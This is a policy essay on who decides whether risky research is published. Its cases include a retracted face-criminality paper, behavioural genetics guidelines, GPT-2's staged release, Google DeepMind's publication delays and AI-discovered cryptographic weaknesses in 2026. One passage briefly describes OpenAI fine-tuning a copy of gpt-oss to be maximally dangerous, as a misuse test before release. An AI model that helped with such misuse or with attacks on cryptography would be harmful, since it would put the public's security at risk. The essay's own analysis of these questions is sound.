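Criticism of method would not help much either. *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*, a retracted paper by Hashemi and Hall, used deep learning to try to predict criminality from faces, and other scientists criticised its methods as flawed. A reviewer can reject such a paper without considering harm. But better methods make software that recognises ethnicity more accurate, and therefore more useful for surveillance.

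The face-recognition study was an easy case for a harm test because its authors named border control and public security as applications. It would have been harder if they had described the same method as a general advance in image analysis. In that case, reviewers could have looked at which groups the researchers had chosen to distinguish and asked whether the research needed those labels.

Complaints about how a paper describes a group sometimes precede a retraction too. The Uyghur Human Rights Project complained to *BMC Public Health* about "blatant stereotyping" in a study, and the editor retracted it four months later, according to the organization's own *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal*. But the complaint also raised broader concerns about research ethics, so the timing doesn't show which part persuaded the editor.

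### Behavioural geneticists write their own rules

Some researchers would rather change how their field works than leave these decisions to editors. A working group of 19 scholars, led by Erik Parens of the Hastings Center and Michelle Meyer of Geisinger, reported in 2023 on the ethics of studying links between genes and behaviour or social outcomes. They agreed that sensitive studies need a special justification, including a convincing argument that the design could produce valid results. Only some of them also wanted the expected social benefits to outweigh the risks, according to Lab Manager, a trade magazine. The group was divided, like Springer Nature and its critics, over whether sound methods are enough.

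In May 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* published *Early-career-researcher-led best practices for social science and behavioural genetics* (Straub, Harerimana and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals written partly in response to companies that offer to screen embryos for traits such as IQ. These companies use polygenic indices, which combine the estimated effects of many genetic variants into one score. The researchers also worry about violent misuse. The man who carried out the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, had cited genetic studies to support his claims about Black people.

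A manuscript version, *Towards unified best practices in behavioural and social science genetics*, explains why such scores are easy to overstate. In the largest family-based study to date, they accounted for a median of only 0.1 per cent of the variation in a range of behavioural traits. Even for common diseases, scores developed in people of European ancestry lose more than half their predictive power in people of African ancestry.

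Straub and colleagues want authors to state whether a study aims to predict an outcome or explain it, and to say how small the effects are in practice. They also recommend that researchers involve affected groups when designing a study and, where possible, compare members of the same family, which reduces the risk of mistaking a difference in upbringing or ancestry for a genetic effect. They list a drawback and a counterargument for each main proposal. For example, they concede that community involvement takes time and money and that not every project can support it.

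These proposals are more specific than the publisher's guidance, and most would improve the science regardless of concerns about harm. A reviewer can check whether a paper reports an effect size properly much more easily than whether it undermines a group's dignity. Involving affected groups at the design stage also avoids one of the critics' objections, because the groups would advise before anyone knew the results and could not veto publication.

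Other proposals look weaker. Straub and colleagues want papers to routinely include sections on ethics and broader impacts, but experience at AI conferences suggests that many authors would write something brief or formulaic. They also recommend replacing "genetic potential" and "predisposition" with "genetic likelihood", because they think the existing terms make outcomes sound fixed. The new phrase might help, but readers could misunderstand it too. It would be easy to test on members of the public before a whole field adopted it.

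The group cannot enforce any of this. It acknowledges in its manuscript that a code of conduct may seem performative unless journals or training programmes hold researchers to it. A journal could adopt the checks on aims, effect sizes and study design without giving its editors new power to refuse a sound paper. Companies that sell embryo screening could still ignore these checks, because they can market a test without publishing in a journal.

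## Case histories: AI results released or withheld by their developers

Wiley could attach a warning to the face-recognition paper because its authors had submitted it to a journal. Many AI researchers publish their work first and submit it to a conference later, if at all, and companies release much of their most important work themselves.

### Routes around review

A team can release an AI result as a preprint, a report on its own website, code, or weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with suitable computers can use them to run the model. Conference reviewers usually see only the paper, though the weights can matter more for misuse, and the developer cannot recall copies of them.

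Preprints were already normal in machine learning before conferences began to ask about harm. In 2017 Charles Sutton and Linan Gong matched papers from selective computer science conferences to preprints on arXiv, the main server for the field. More than 60 per cent of the machine-learning papers were on arXiv. Of that year's matched papers across computer science, 56 per cent had been posted before or during peer review. These figures are old, and they leave out preprints that never reached a conference.

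arXiv's volunteer moderators check whether a submission is on topic, properly presented and of scholarly interest. They do not review it as a journal would, and their published standards include no test for dual-use risk. Recent changes have also been about quality. In October 2025 the computer science section stopped taking survey and position papers that no journal or conference had accepted, because it was receiving too many, some of them written by AI. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, mention that arXiv has also publicised sanctions over invented citations.

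bioRxiv states that it screens every manuscript for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk, as well as for plagiarism and unscientific content. It doesn't seem to publish a count of the papers it turns away, so we know its policy but not how strictly staff apply it. The automated screen of bioRxiv abstracts described earlier cannot tell us either, since nobody established which of the flagged papers were dangerous.

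arXiv could copy this rule for a few narrow subjects, such as software that designs toxins. A general harm check would be much harder, because moderators handle more than 20,000 submissions a month and AI papers can do harm in many more ways than biology papers. Authors could also post a refused paper on their own websites.

Sites that host models sometimes restrict access to them after release. In 2022 Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, blocked downloads of a language model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, but people who had already downloaded the model still had it.

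### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a prompt in fluent English. OpenAI published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam or abuse. OpenAI acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to give everyone else time to prepare. It promised to review the decision in six months.

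Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's danger for publicity. Others pointed out that academics could not check claims about a model they could not run. The second complaint was more serious, because the people most likely to find out whether GPT-2 was dangerous, or to build a detector for its output, were among those without access. OpenAI partly addressed this by sharing the larger versions with a few outside research groups.

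OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and all 1.5 billion in November. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from these versions out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the August version, which was a fair argument for releasing it. A group at the Middlebury Institute found a different danger, that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their own cause.

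By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found people discussing misuse on public forums, but it could not monitor private ones, and it could not reliably recognise text written by GPT-2. Its detector identified about 95 per cent of text from the full model, but OpenAI thought this too inaccurate to use alone. Without a comparison, we cannot tell whether the staged release prevented some harm or GPT-2 was of little use to criminals, who could already write spam.

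The delay did not keep a model of that size from the public. In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the original, two recent Brown University graduates released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. They estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 in computing.

Companies have since moved away from the staged release used for GPT-2. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020 only as an online service, which let it watch for misuse and cut off users. Other developers publish weights outright, as OpenAI did again in August 2025 with gpt-oss. Before that release, OpenAI trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. This was a better test than anything OpenAI did in February 2019, because it measured what a determined misuser could do with the weights. But OpenAI still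 set the threshold itself and decided whether to release the model.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules, 2025

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to current and former staff, "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and authors had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Some of the staff said the company was reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look bad.

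Staff also described a blocked paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which managers reportedly feared would look like an attack on a rival. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocked papers about security flaws and said it gave the affected company a chance to fix a flaw before publishing. Google DeepMind officially said that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

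Both accounts could be true of different papers. A company that delays a paper on a security flaw in a rival's product protects users while the rival fixes it, and also avoids a quarrel with the rival. In 2023, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving GPT-4's size, training data and methods out of its technical report, and readers could not tell whether it would have withheld them for safety alone.

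The pattern of delays would be more informative than the stated reasons. If safety were the main concern, we would expect the delay to depend on how long a fix takes, and harmless papers to come out promptly even when they are commercially valuable. A standard six-month wait for strategic papers looks more like an attempt to protect a commercial lead. Withholding unflattering results is even harder to justify on safety grounds, because customers and regulators need to know when a model is less safe than its rivals.

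Google DeepMind could answer this by publishing the number of papers it delayed each year, with the main reason for each delay and how long it lasted. Its total number of publications would not answer it, because a company can release hundreds of papers a year and still withhold the few most important ones.

### Weaknesses in internet cryptography, 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers,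 and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

#### A confusing week

The public had learned of the findings piecemeal, first from employees' vague posts and from researchers who said they had seen the results, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*. Some of the rumours were mistaken. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks that many people misread the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were withholding breakthroughs.

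On 30 November Anthropic published research on a theoretical attack against the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. On 2 December the US National Security Agency and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. Many people confused these discoveries with Anthropic's published research. An academic cryptographer told Paoletto (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*) that such a warning was "quite rare". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared as investors tried to make sense of the warnings.

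Officials and the companies could probably have prevented some of this by issuing the 5 December statement with the first warning. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has yet said whether the findings break the affected cryptography or only weaken the assumptions behind it. Answering that question might calm people without naming an algorithm, but attackers would also learn how much they could gain by looking for the weakness.

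#### What outsiders could confirm

The best outside confirmation came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. But the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and it is unclear whether British mathematicians had checked the work themselves. When asked why the details were secret, Whitehouse said that was a question for the NSA.

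We therefore have good reason to believe that the weaknesses exist, but we have only the word of those involved that secrecy is the best response. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but this is only mildly reassuring because the evidence is secret.

#### How long secrecy can help

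The case for withholding is stronger here than it was for GPT-2, because a defence exists and takes time to install. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. Whitehouse said about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, but Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030.

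Secrecy may not last that long. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each year that a hostile group finds the weaknesses independently. The chance that none has done so is about 84 per cent after six months and 24 per cent after four years. The true rate is unknown, and the companies have withheld information that would help outsiders estimate it, including whether they found the same weaknesses and how much time passed between their discoveries. If both found the same one within weeks of each other, a third laboratory could soon find it too.

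The warnings may also help attackers by revealing that there is something to find. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how one expert tried to infer the hidden discovery from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out. Any useful instruction to defenders may give a similar clue, so redaction protects less once officials start telling people what to replace.

Neither company has announced a date or condition for publishing more. Even after the move to new standards is complete, publishing the details may not be entirely safe. If the affected cryptography is used to keep messages secret, someone who recorded old messages could still use the details to read them.

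#### Who should have known first

Anthropic and OpenAI warned a government that both defends networks and breaks codes, whereas researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the people who can fix it. Soghoian, who writes about privacy and national security, observes that many cryptographers distrust the NSA. He asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, though he has no evidence that it did. He also complains, more practically, that NIST, the agency responsible for civilian standards, said very little, and that the independent experts who could have explained the danger are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. He fears that panic will lead organisations to rush their upgrades and cause failures.

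Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, which is compatible with much of Soghoian's complaint. A few weeks of silence followed by one clear statement might have caused less alarm than several days of hints, provided nobody leaked.

The companies also defend looking for weaknesses at all, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) holds that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. This is a good reason to continue the research, although it also suits two companies that would rather not face new restrictions. But if adversaries are likely to find the same things anyway, secrecy can only be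 temporary, and the companies should plan for when it ends.

In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), on improved attacks that did not affect any system in use. In November, Knodel writes, it shared the post-quantum findings privately before publishing them. It withheld only the weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on now, which suggests a rule of publishing findings unless they affect systems in use. If this is the rule, Anthropic could state it publicly so that outsiders could check later decisions against it.

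### How company decisions differ from a journal's

| Case | Who decides | Can outsiders check the reason? | What triggers fuller disclosure | Could a rival publish anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal screening | Editors, with advisers | Seldom, if the paper is refused | Revision, or acceptance elsewhere | Yes, and so could the author |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Partly, using the paper and the smaller models | Reviews of misuse between stages | Yes, and two graduates did |
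| Google DeepMind's papers | Managers and colleagues | No | Reportedly six months for some papers; nothing known for blocked ones | Yes, if it has the same idea |
| Cryptography | Two companies, consulting the US government | Britain confirmed the discovery, not the need for secrecy | Nothing announced | Yes, if it finds the weaknesses |

A company can keep a result secret more effectively than a journal can, because it controls the files and employs the people who know. An author rejected by one journal can submit to another or post a preprint, but a company's researchers usually cannot. If their managers wrongly block a useful paper, the result may stay unpublished until someone else repeats the work. Companies, unlike most editors, can also make money by delaying publication.

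A company that keeps a result secret cannot stop a less cautious group from publishing it. If Google DeepMind delays publishing a method for six months, a university group that finds the same method in three can publish it first. The cryptography case was unusual because two rivals made the same choice. Both had already gone to the same government, which gave them a way to coordinate that most AI researchers do not have.

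### Proposals for publication norms, 2019–2026

Most proposals try to move the decision away from a single author, company or editor. Each has a different weakness.

Review inside the laboratory is the easiest kind to arrange, and most of the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 favoured it. Reviewers inside a company can see code and unpublished results, and can act before a preprint appears. The objection is that they work for the company, and staff accounts of Google DeepMind show how a process for reviewing papers can come to protect a product.

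After two workshops with the Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies and civil-society groups, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) proposed that independent expert panels or agreed benchmarks help set an acceptable level of risk. A panel would be less biased than a company's managers, but it could be slow, and an author who disagreed with it could still post the paper. Benchmarks would be quicker to apply, but somebody would first have to find a measure that predicts real harm.

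The institute also wanted conferences to record each paper they reject because of risk, with its subfield and its authors' institution, so that others could check for discrimination. In a small subfield, those two facts might identify the authors unless conferences combined several years of records.

The institute also proposed stricter publication requirements for papers that reviewers consider riskier. This would save effort on harmless papers, but it would give authors a reason to play down danger, and it relies on reviewers who often disagree about which papers are worrying. The institute also suggested that researchers publish their expected results, including social effects, before they begin, much as psychologists register their hypotheses. That would show whether researchers had thought about harm early. For the most dangerous projects, though, publishing these expectations would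 reveal the goal to attackers and competitors, so it would be safer to deposit them confidentially.

The institute foresaw that impact statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research, and many of the statements authors later wrote were as thin as it feared. It also favoured openness, citing the example of cryptographers, who let as many people as possible search their systems for flaws. Six years later, the clearest case for keeping a finding secret came from cryptography. Researchers can reconcile the two positions by keeping testing open but warning defenders before publishing a serious flaw in a system that people are using.

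Managed access can work well for a model that stays on the developer's computers, because the developer can log what people do and stop them. It works poorly when the developer gives out the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked them. Even without leaks, a company that vets applicants can turn away its critics. An outside body could vet them instead, as in the protein-design case, if someone paid for it.

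Independent review of decisions to withhold results became a more urgent question in late 2026. Soghoian notes that the US government already has a process for deciding whether to disclose the security flaws it finds, but he thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part. In November, 21 cryptographers formed a group to advise on disclosing cryptographic breaks and communicating with those affected (CircleID, *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*).

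Such a group would have the expertise that most journal editors lack, and no product to protect. The main objection is that its members would have to learn a secret to judge it, and every extra reader could leak it. Members who promised silence also could not explain their verdict to outsiders. They could still make a limited public statement, for instance that they had seen the evidence, agreed with the delay and would look at it again in six months. The public would learn more about the reason for secrecy from that than it did from Britain's confirmation.

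A final group of proposals applies before anyone has a result to publish. Jimenez and colleagues want AI systems that do scientific research to be limited in their dangerous capabilities, tested by people who try to misuse them, and evaluated before release. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These controls could prevent some dangerous papers that no editor or moderator would have caught. But a developer cannot enforce them on weights that others have already downloaded. Safeguards against attacking cryptography will also block academics whose job is to test it, unless the developer finds a way to distinguish them from attackers.
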